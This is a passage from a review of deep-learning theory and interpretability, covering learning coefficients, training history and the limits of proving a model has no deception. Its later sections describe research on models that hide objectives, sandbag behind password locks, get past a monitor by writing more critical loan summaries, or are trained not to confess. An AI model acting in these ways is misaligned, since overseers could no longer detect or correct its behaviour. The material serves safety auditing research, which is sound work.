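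The result of the other experiment is harder to predict by common sense. A transformer has to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested ("(())()" is, "))((" is not). Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly: Nested, which checks the nesting, and Equal-Count, which only compares the bracket counts. On the omitted strings, a model that follows Nested scores close to 1 because it rejects them, while a model that follows Equal-Count scores close to 0 because it accepts them.

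Because both solutions have the same training loss, the theory predicts that raising the LLC of one should favour the other. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of each solution to individual training strings in 30 models, and picked out the strings for which the two susceptibilities differed most. One kind, "almost nested" strings such as "(())()))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise the LLC of Nested. The other kind, "almost equal" strings, have two extra opening or two extra closing brackets and an ordering that is mostly wrong from early on, and should raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the strings' labels don't directly indicate which rule to follow.

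They generated more strings of each kind, made two altered datasets, and trained 100 new models on each of the three:

| Training data | Effect on the LLC of Nested | Effect on the LLC of Equal-Count | Mean accuracy on the strings left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell sharply | Fell slightly | 0.497 |

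The first altered dataset worked as planned, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The second also moved the models in the intended direction, but Wang and Murfet report that it did so by an unintended mechanism. They had meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but both solutions became simpler, Nested much more so. The outcome still fits the theory, because only the difference between the two LLCs matters, but they had miscalculated the individual effects. They suggest that the equation, which holds for tiny changes in the data, may be inaccurate for changes this large. So researchers can use susceptibilities to choose useful data even when the predicted effects on each solution are unreliable.

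*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a 15-million-parameter transformer. The model learned to generate grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that it would learn the path rule more easily from grids with fewer occupied squares. Hitchcock and colleagues retrained the model on data biased toward sparser or denser grids, and it did learn faster from the sparser ones.

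### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayesian learning?

The most serious objection to singular learning theory is that it describes Bayesian learning, while neural networks are in practice trained by gradient descent. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between gradient descent and the posterior among the theory's open problems. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by the theory's proponents, concedes that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

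Grokking shows why the difference between training steps and evidence matters. In the formula for the odds, the preferred solution changes because $n$, the number of examples, increases. In a grokking run, the dataset and therefore the posterior stay fixed, yet the network switches from one solution to another. The formula might still predict the final solution, but the delay depends on how fast gradient descent learns each one, which the circuit efficiency explanation includes as a separate factor. The comparison fits language models better because they usually see new text at each step, but the number of steps is still not the same as the amount of evidence.

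The bracket task raises a similar problem. If two rules have equal losses and their LLCs differ by just 1, then with 100,000 examples the odds favor the rule with the lower LLC by about 100,000 to 1, so a Bayesian learner should almost always choose it. But models trained on the original data split between the two rules. Unless the rules' LLCs were almost exactly equal, the random seed and the order of the data must have influenced the choice, and the formula leaves out that influence. The theory usefully predicted which way the split would move, but not its proportions.

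Proponents have replied with experiments and mathematics. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis, and cite their own results as support because interventions derived from the posterior had the predicted effects under gradient descent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, the weights eventually settle into something close to a softened version of the posterior, adjusted for which regions the process can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that a noisy form of gradient descent, once among solutions of equal loss, is pulled towards the more degenerate ones, where more directions leave the loss unchanged. The proof does not cover networks with non-analytic activation functions, such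 as the widely used ReLU. Both results mainly concern training after the network has reached a low-loss region, and do not establish which region it reaches first.

A second objection is that a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss doesn't show that one solution has overtaken another. The three-part model of induction heads by Singh and colleagues produces the same S-shaped curve because each part learns slowly until the others work. The reply is that a Bayesian transition may still underlie a sudden change in training, which can be tested because the later solution should have a lower loss and a higher LLC. Zhongtian Chen and co-authors (2023) found matching transitions under Bayesian learning and gradient descent in very small autoencoders. But in the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC sometimes fell. This doesn't refute the theory, because a lower LLC at constant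 loss would also make a solution more probable, but Hoogland and colleagues describe a full explanation as an open problem. An S-shaped curve is therefore a reason to measure the LLC before and after the change, but is not itself evidence of a phase transition.

Finally, the models tested are tiny. Timaeus answers that its researchers have estimated LLCs in models with billions of parameters, often getting consistent results from a few hundred samples. That removes a practical obstacle to measurement, but it doesn't show that the theory's predictions hold at that size. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of the sampling methods, also notes that researchers have estimated the LLC in large networks, but it cites the work on autoencoders, small transformers and regression described above for the link between the LLC and behaviour. Susceptibilities take more computation to estimate, and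 the largest model retrained in the experiments described here had 15 million parameters. Timaeus says that its results do not yet establish whether the techniques will work on the largest models or make them safer.

### Learning mechanics

Other theorists hope to predict training without the Bayesian comparison. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many separate results are starting to form a single theory, which it calls learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, the theory would follow how a system moves, in this case how the weights change during training, and would describe overall quantities without tracking every weight.

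Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of the average case more than rigorous bounds on the worst case. Classical learning theory tried to prove guarantees that hold for any data. Such guarantees must cover data that is much harder to learn from than real text or images, and neural networks generalise much better than the guarantees can explain. An average-case theory would instead predict what usually happens with realistic data and training methods. In the bracket task, it might predict that about half of the models will learn to check nesting. That would help someone choose training data, but they would still have to test any particular model to find out which rule it had learned.

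Engineers can already use a theory of how a network's width affects its training to tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory strictly applies to extremely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works at ordinary sizes. They respond to the objection that large language models are too complicated for such theory by arguing that partial theories of this kind are useful long before anyone can explain a whole model.

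Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside trained networks, is its biology. Interpretability researchers would discover things that need explaining, as they did with induction heads and the rotation circuit for modular addition. Theorists would explain how such mechanisms form and work out when common assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. Neither field could replace the other, because a theory of averages is too coarse to explain what a feature means and interpretability is still mostly qualitative. Simon and colleagues see developmental interpretability as having the same goal as learning mechanics but using different tools.

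Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimises some precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit the data, and if so, which one. Circuit efficiency and the LLC are two candidates, and both have led to successful predictions in small networks. But almost all the tests of both so far have used small, handcrafted cases, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many such cases. Success in these tests may therefore be a poor guide to which measure, if either, applies to large models.

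## Does a component's training history change what we should believe about it?

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, thinks that even people who only want to know what a finished network does usually have reason to study how it got that way. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she compares researchers who examine only finished models to naturalists before Darwin, who explained animals' traits without asking how they had evolved.

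### Saphra's argument

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra uses the example of an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each mother. The markings probably help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. This explains them better than camouflage, which was European scientists' first explanation. Some of the evidence is historical, since bird species that spread to islands without such parasites gradually lose their egg markings.

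A component that looks important in a finished network may be misleading in similar ways:

- Vestige: it did useful work early in training but no longer does.
- Side effect: training produced it, but it never did anything useful.
- Stepping stone: the finished model doesn't need it, but training relied on it to get there.

Ablation can't reliably distinguish a vestige from a stepping stone. Removing a vestige may do damage because the rest of the network has become entangled with it, while removing a stepping stone may do none. Ablation also gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training, which can cause erratic behaviour whatever the component does.

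Saphra therefore sorts evidence by whether it comes from finished models or from their development, and by whether researchers observed one model, compared many or intervened. Her main example is the syntactic attention that Chen and colleagues suppressed in BERT:

| | Finished models | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Some heads attend along grammatical links | Syntactic attention appears, then grammar scores rise |
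| Correlation | No link with grammar scores across 25 seeds | – |
| Intervention | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others | Suppressing the attention during training lowers grammar scores |

In *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property, and that watching training can't replace experiments when the claim is about causes. She proposes only that researchers repeat any analysis on several checkpoints, which is often impossible for commercial models. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

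Saphra also co-wrote *Position*, the 2026 paper calling for a science of AI that can predict the results of training, intervene in it and eventually design it. The paper treats each ability as harder than the one before and dependent on it. These abilities are signs of progress and not the goal itself, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trial and error, without knowing why either worked. So far, researchers can routinely predict little besides the loss.

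### The weights determine the behaviour

A finished network's weights determine its output for every input or, in a language model, the probability of every possible next token. If two training runs reached exactly the same weights by different routes, the two models would respond identically to every test and every ablation. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $H$ the training history and $B$ any statement about what the model does. Then

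$$P(B\mid\theta,H)=P(B\mid\theta).$$

Someone who fully understood the weights would learn nothing more about the model's behaviour from its training history. *Position* responds to four other objections, including the view that engineers can manage without theory, but not to this one.

The equation is correct, but it assumes a reader who can work out everything that follows from the weights. Researchers have the weights but know only some of the consequences, such as the results of a few ablations. If $E$ is this partial evidence, $P(B\mid E,H)$ can differ from $P(B\mid E)$. Suppose ablating a head in the finished model has almost no effect. The head may be useless, or it may have backups like those in the indirect-object circuit. If ablating it at earlier checkpoints did serious damage, and the damage shrank as other heads learned the same job, the second explanation becomes more likely.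 A thorough enough study of the final weights would also have found the backups, but the checkpoints help researchers decide where to look.

Some questions, such as whether another random seed would produce the same head, are about many networks rather than one set of weights. How further training will change the head depends on the present weights, the new data and the optimiser's stored state, so in principle we again don't need the training history. But an explanation of what the weights compute doesn't cover how gradient descent will change them, and earlier checkpoints at least show how it has changed them so far.

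Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. She wanted to say that each run had become trapped in its own region of the loss landscape. But the final models alone could not have ruled out the simpler explanation that one cluster contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

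### Neurons left over from early training

Saphra's favourite warning concerns networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. The usual measure is a selectivity index,

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

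Ablating such neurons in finished networks often does little harm, even though they look like natural building blocks for a classifier. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised selectivity in the loss to test whether networks need to learn it at all, training 20 networks for each penalty strength. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, the right penalty strength improved test accuracy by over 2%. In the smaller ResNet20, trained on a different set of images, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost eliminate it with an accuracy drop of about 2%.

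In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop these neurons if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity through the training of ResNet-50, which has four successive modules of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It stayed high in the last module, where one would expect neurons to distinguish classes, but fell back within a few epochs in the other three. In two of those three modules, ablating the most selective neurons clearly did more damage early in training than later.

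Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty to the first three modules. Networks penalised from the start learned much worse, while those penalised only after the first epoch did about as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a short period when the network needed them.

The network may not have needed selectivity early in training. Ablating random neurons in these layers did more damage than ablating the most selective ones at every epoch, even when selectivity was at its peak. When the researchers lifted the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so the early suppression did no lasting harm. But selectivity may have risen late in that network, so the result doesn't show that it could have done without selectivity altogether.

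*Position* cites this work as an explanation of why selective neurons damage performance. The work explains why the neurons exist, but not why discouraging them sometimes raises accuracy. Saphra's statement to Quanta Magazine that preventing selectivity improves performance is also too general, since it was true of ResNet18 but not of ResNet20. Ablation had already suggested that the finished networks could do without most of these neurons. The training history didn't change that conclusion, but it explained why the neurons could exist without having a purpose now.

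### Abilities that fade

A mechanism may also work well and still be temporary. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a task that can be solved in two ways. Each input shows eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more character for the model to label. Three of the eight images show the same character as the last one, so the model can find a match and copy its label. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

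Two tests separate these strategies. One randomly reassigns the labels, so only copying from the input works. The other includes no matching character, so only memory works. Copying improved, peaked and then declined, while memory slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. Most runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and saw no decline.

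Penalising large weights kept the copying ability from fading, at least while the runs lasted. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising. Varma and colleagues use the same kind of difference to explain grokking, although here the network moves from the more general solution to the less general one. Wider models also lost the ability more slowly. Extra width consistently helped models trained only to memorise, but not those trained only to copy, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the two mechanisms compete for space in the residual stream.

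A correct explanation of such a model at its peak would become false later in the same run, and neither the loss nor accuracy on the training task would show the change. Nobody has shown that this happens in large language models. The experiments used artificial tasks and two seeds per setting. The ability lasted longer when there were more classes or when some classes were moderately more common than others, as with words in a language.

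Language models show a change in the heads associated with in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which condense the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

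Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they ablated one kind of head, they spared the heads that scored highest for the other. Removing function vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. But induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, which is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. So part of the apparent disagreement about what induction heads do comes from different definitions of "in-context learning." Olsson and colleagues had also described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

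Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function vector mechanism. They didn't test this by removing induction heads during training, and some function vector heads never scored high for induction. They also consider that the heads may keep doing induction alongside other work, which would spread their attention and lower the score.

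These results don't establish that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights, although *Position* interprets them that way. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models, so they didn't measure how reliance changed during training. And a function vector represents a task the model has inferred from the prompt, not one it has memorised. The small transformers that switched from copying to memory fit *Position*'s description better.

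### Features in untrained networks

The simplest historical comparison needs only one extra checkpoint, the random weights from before training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on random versions of them. Some versions used the saved starting weights, and in others they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

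In a common automated method for scoring features, a language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether the activating words in other passages are marked correctly. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The method can detect meaningless features, because scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

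An untrained network may have features that make sense because it still passes on information about which word it received, and language itself has plenty of structure. The features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas those of trained networks were less token-specific in later layers. "Responds to this word" can accurately describe a feature in either kind of network, so a high score shows that the description fits without showing that the model learned anything.

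Interventions may not solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, either freezing them at random values or keeping them close to those values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When tested on using their features to make targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own features. Comparing the trained model with an untrained version would not have exposed this problem, because the fault lies in the autoencoder and the tests used to evaluate it.

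### The same algorithm in different heads

In the cases so far, training history gave reasons to doubt or limit an explanation, but it can also support one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied four simple tasks in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training, including the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had explained in GPT-2.

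Individual heads did not always keep their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance stayed about the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit at the end of training. It resembled the circuit in GPT-2, except that heads that lower the scores of repeated names helped performance, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 hurt it. They divided the circuit into three steps and measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The results were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

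The history supports the claim that these models find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. It undermines the claim that a particular head is a Name Mover, unless the claim names a checkpoint. *Position* concludes that descriptions of individual neurons are at the wrong level, because a scientific theory should describe what stays the same. Whether they are at the wrong level depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit one finished model has to know which heads perform the task in that model, even if they have done so only briefly.

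Up to half of a step's effect could also come from other mechanisms. All the models belong to one family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may give different results.

### Can one explain a change without explaining a part?

Hubinger holds that understanding how a model changes requires first understanding the model at some point in training. Much of the best work follows that order. Nanda et al. and Tigges et al. both worked backwards from a finished circuit. Muşat et al. found a simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head, then used a simplified model to explain where the structure came from.

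Work with coarse measures suggests that some training explanations don't depend on a component explanation, if an account of when and why a behaviour appears counts as a training explanation. The selectivity index measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class, but not what the neuron contributes to the network's answer. Ranadive and colleagues used it to find when selectivity rises and when suppressing selectivity does harm. Singh and colleagues used only behavioural tests to determine when copying rises and falls, and found that weight penalties and width affect it, without identifying a circuit. The LLC is another coarse measure.

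Hubinger's claim holds up better for mechanisms. Ranadive and colleagues say they don't know how early selectivity helps the network learn. Singh and colleagues suggest that induction heads may do the copying, and that memory prevails because attention never matches characters perfectly, but they leave both ideas to future work. Their experiments identify conditions that change the outcome, but not the steps by which the network reaches it.

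An explanation of the finished model does not always explain earlier checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues tested for the algorithm found at the end of training. If an earlier checkpoint had used a different algorithm, its scores would have been low, but researchers would have had to analyze that checkpoint separately to identify the algorithm.

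## What would show that something is nowhere in a model?

Olsson and colleagues had unusually good support for their claim that one-layer models have no induction heads, because they could test every head and the usual circuit can't be built in one layer. Claims of absence that matter for safety rarely have such support. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger points out that a model is safe only if none of its parts is dangerous, so showing that one part is safe isn't enough.

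To claim that X exists in a model, a researcher needs one component and a convincing explanation of it. The explanation may be wrong, as when a patch works only by activating a dormant path, but critics at least know which component to re-examine. To claim that X exists nowhere, a researcher needs much more:

- a list of candidates that leaves nothing out
- a test for X that gives the right answer on every candidate
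- a way to catch X when several parts produce it together and no single part has it

### Listing the candidates

In a footnote, Hubinger compares his two kinds of claim to levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks statements about whole numbers by their quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). He puts claims about a chosen part at the bottom and whole-model claims at all the levels above. The comparison is loose, because the higher levels come from quantifiers that range over infinitely many numbers. "Some number below 100 has this property" stays at the bottom, since one could check every case. "Some head in GPT-2 small does induction" is the same kind of statement, with 144 heads to check. Even an activation space has finitely many directions on a real computer, because the computer stores numbers to limited precision.

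In principle, one could check everything, but it would take too much computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about $3\times10^{28}$ sets of 26, the size of the indirect-object circuit. Even without the MLPs, a computer that tested a billion of these sets every second would need more than 900 billion years to test them all.

The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit avoided such a search by starting from a behaviour they could produce at will and working backwards from the output. This shortcut doesn't work for the models that worry Hubinger most, because nobody can trigger their bad behaviour.

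Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's list can be tested separately, but Paulo and Belrose found that the list changes with the autoencoder's random seed. A feature's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model.

Hubinger says deception could stay hidden in parts of a model that nobody has explained, or in the interactions between parts that people have explained. Explaining more components helps only with the first case. A model that knew about interpretability tools might also make itself harder to inspect just by rarely thinking about deception.

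In theory, one could explain parts until the whole model was understood, then check for X directly. Hubinger mentions this route but doesn't expect it to be the easiest. The field is also far from completing it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers say they are disappointed by progress on such ambitious work, including their own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

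### Deciding what counts as X

A vague definition is a bigger problem for a claim that something is absent from a model than for a claim that it is present. Researchers who find a suspicious component can describe what it does and let readers decide whether to call it deception, but to claim that a model contains no deception, they must first decide what counts as deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard this is. They want to detect strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To separate it from simpler behaviour, they borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs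 because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player. They see no reason to assume that the levels share an internal mechanism, so a test that works on one may fail on another.

One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether the model planned to conceal its reasons or picked up a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities.

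Other cases are ambiguous too. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing the part it was given. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may be honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a detector catches strategic deception.

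Even with a clear definition, there may be no component to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. They don't think this exact mechanism is very likely in language models, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause. If deception worked like this, researchers could examine every component and correctly report that none was a deception mechanism, even though the model deceives. Researchers who claim that X is absent therefore have to specify whether X is a mechanism or a behaviour.

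### What a failed search is worth

Because nobody can search a large model exhaustively, researchers have to decide how much an incomplete search should reassure them. That depends mostly on its sensitivity, the probability that it finds X when X is present. Let $p$ be the probability that X is present before the search, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the probability of a false alarm when X is absent. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

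$$P(X\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With a starting probability of 10% and no false alarms, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Probability that X is present after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

False alarms also make a negative result less informative. Suppose X has a 10% starting probability of being present and a search has 90% sensitivity. A negative result lowers that probability to 1.1% if the search raises no false alarms, but only to 2.2% if it raises them on half of all models without X. If the search raises an alarm equally often whether or not X is present, the probability stays at 10%. The result also depends on the starting probability, which for many properties is little more than a guess. If it is 50%, a negative result from a search with 90% sensitivity and no false alarms still leaves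 a 9.1% probability that X is present.

Searching again helps if the second search could find X where the first missed it. If the prior probability that X is in the model is 10%, two independent searches that each have 50% sensitivity and find nothing reduce it to 2.7%. But if the first search missed X because it examined only attention heads and X is in the MLPs, repeating it won't help.

To estimate sensitivity, researchers can plant X in some models and count how often a search finds it. Finding all 20 planted cases supports a sensitivity of at least 86% at 95% confidence, because a search with sensitivity $s$ finds all 20 with probability $s^{20}$, which is below 5% unless $s$ is at least 0.86. With one miss in 20, the lower bound drops to 78%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% at the same confidence level takes 299 planted cases without a miss.

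These figures apply only to cases like the planted ones. If naturally occurring cases are harder to find, a perfect score on planted cases may provide almost no evidence about them. A model that evades inspection is especially difficult. Hubinger notes that if a tool works only on models that aren't deceptive, researchers would need to know a model isn't deceptive before they could trust the tool's results on it.

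### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden property and another team tries to find it. Hubinger recommended these games in 2022 because the second team can't study only the parts that are easiest to explain.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was to please the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The result is encouraging for one model but gives a poor estimate of sensitivity. Even if we treat the teams as interchangeable, three successes out of four support a sensitivity of only about 25% or more at 95% confidence, and only for this objective.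 The exercise also included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both innocent models and models that sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests. Sandbagging could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were innocent, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

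In the first phase, the investigators, known as the blue team, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes trained to detect deception. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and flagged all three innocent models, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but classified only two of the five correctly.

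The probes did better than reading transcripts or trying prompts. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also responded to distracting habits that the red team had given innocent models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved innocent models too, which made it less useful for detection. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any. They warn that sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals may be harder to remove than a password lock. They also say that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

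AuditBench replaces human investigators with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

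With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second language model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue and doesn't look inside that model. Five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these five tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

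Averaged over all the tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so a tool's sensitivity depends on how the researchers made the model. If a search had a sensitivity of 22.2%, failing to find something would lower the probability that the model contains it only from 10% to 8.0%.

Whether a search succeeds also depends on the investigator. In one of the models planted with scepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified the scepticism in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such failures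 may become less common as agents improve.

The benchmark tests an easier task than establishing absence. The agent knows that the researchers have planted a behaviour and only has to name it. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to decide that a model has none, and its success rate doesn't measure false alarms.

### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Safety researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects how easily tools find the planted behaviour. They gave small models of about a billion parameters three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and produced 61 models.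 Stronger quirks might be easier to diagnose, so they adjusted training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model. The seventh is more realistic because it adds the quirk to the original data for one stage of the model's ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk.

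One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to a correct diagnosis 41.1% of the time on average for the trained models, but only 16.3% for the distilled ones and 10.8% for the models with the more realistic training. A researcher who tested the oracle only on the easier models would greatly overestimate its sensitivity to the same quirk in the others.

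No simple correction would fix this, because the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing a quirk's training data with unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two and about as hard to find in four, although many researchers expect mixing to make quirks harder to find. The best results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a new model often doesn't have.

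Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. Their results also come from very small models with harmless quirks, so they may not hold for a large model with a dangerous behaviour.

Planting can also bias the test in the other direction. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that it may damage a model in unrelated ways and make it less like one that anyone would release. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from the Lottery study with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool might therefore miss a quirk in a badly damaged model that it would find in a healthy one. The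 sample is small, and the training method could have affected both the damage and the readability, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Researchers studying deception also may not have planted the right thing. Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would supply the clearly labelled examples they need, but concluded that the problem mostly remains in another form. Training a model to lie may produce only a reflex. Training it on documents that assert a false claim may not make it believe the claim, so researchers would have to check, as they would with any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check just by asking. They can still look for the belief's effects on other behaviour, but only if they choose a belief that has such effects.

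### Models built to be hard to search

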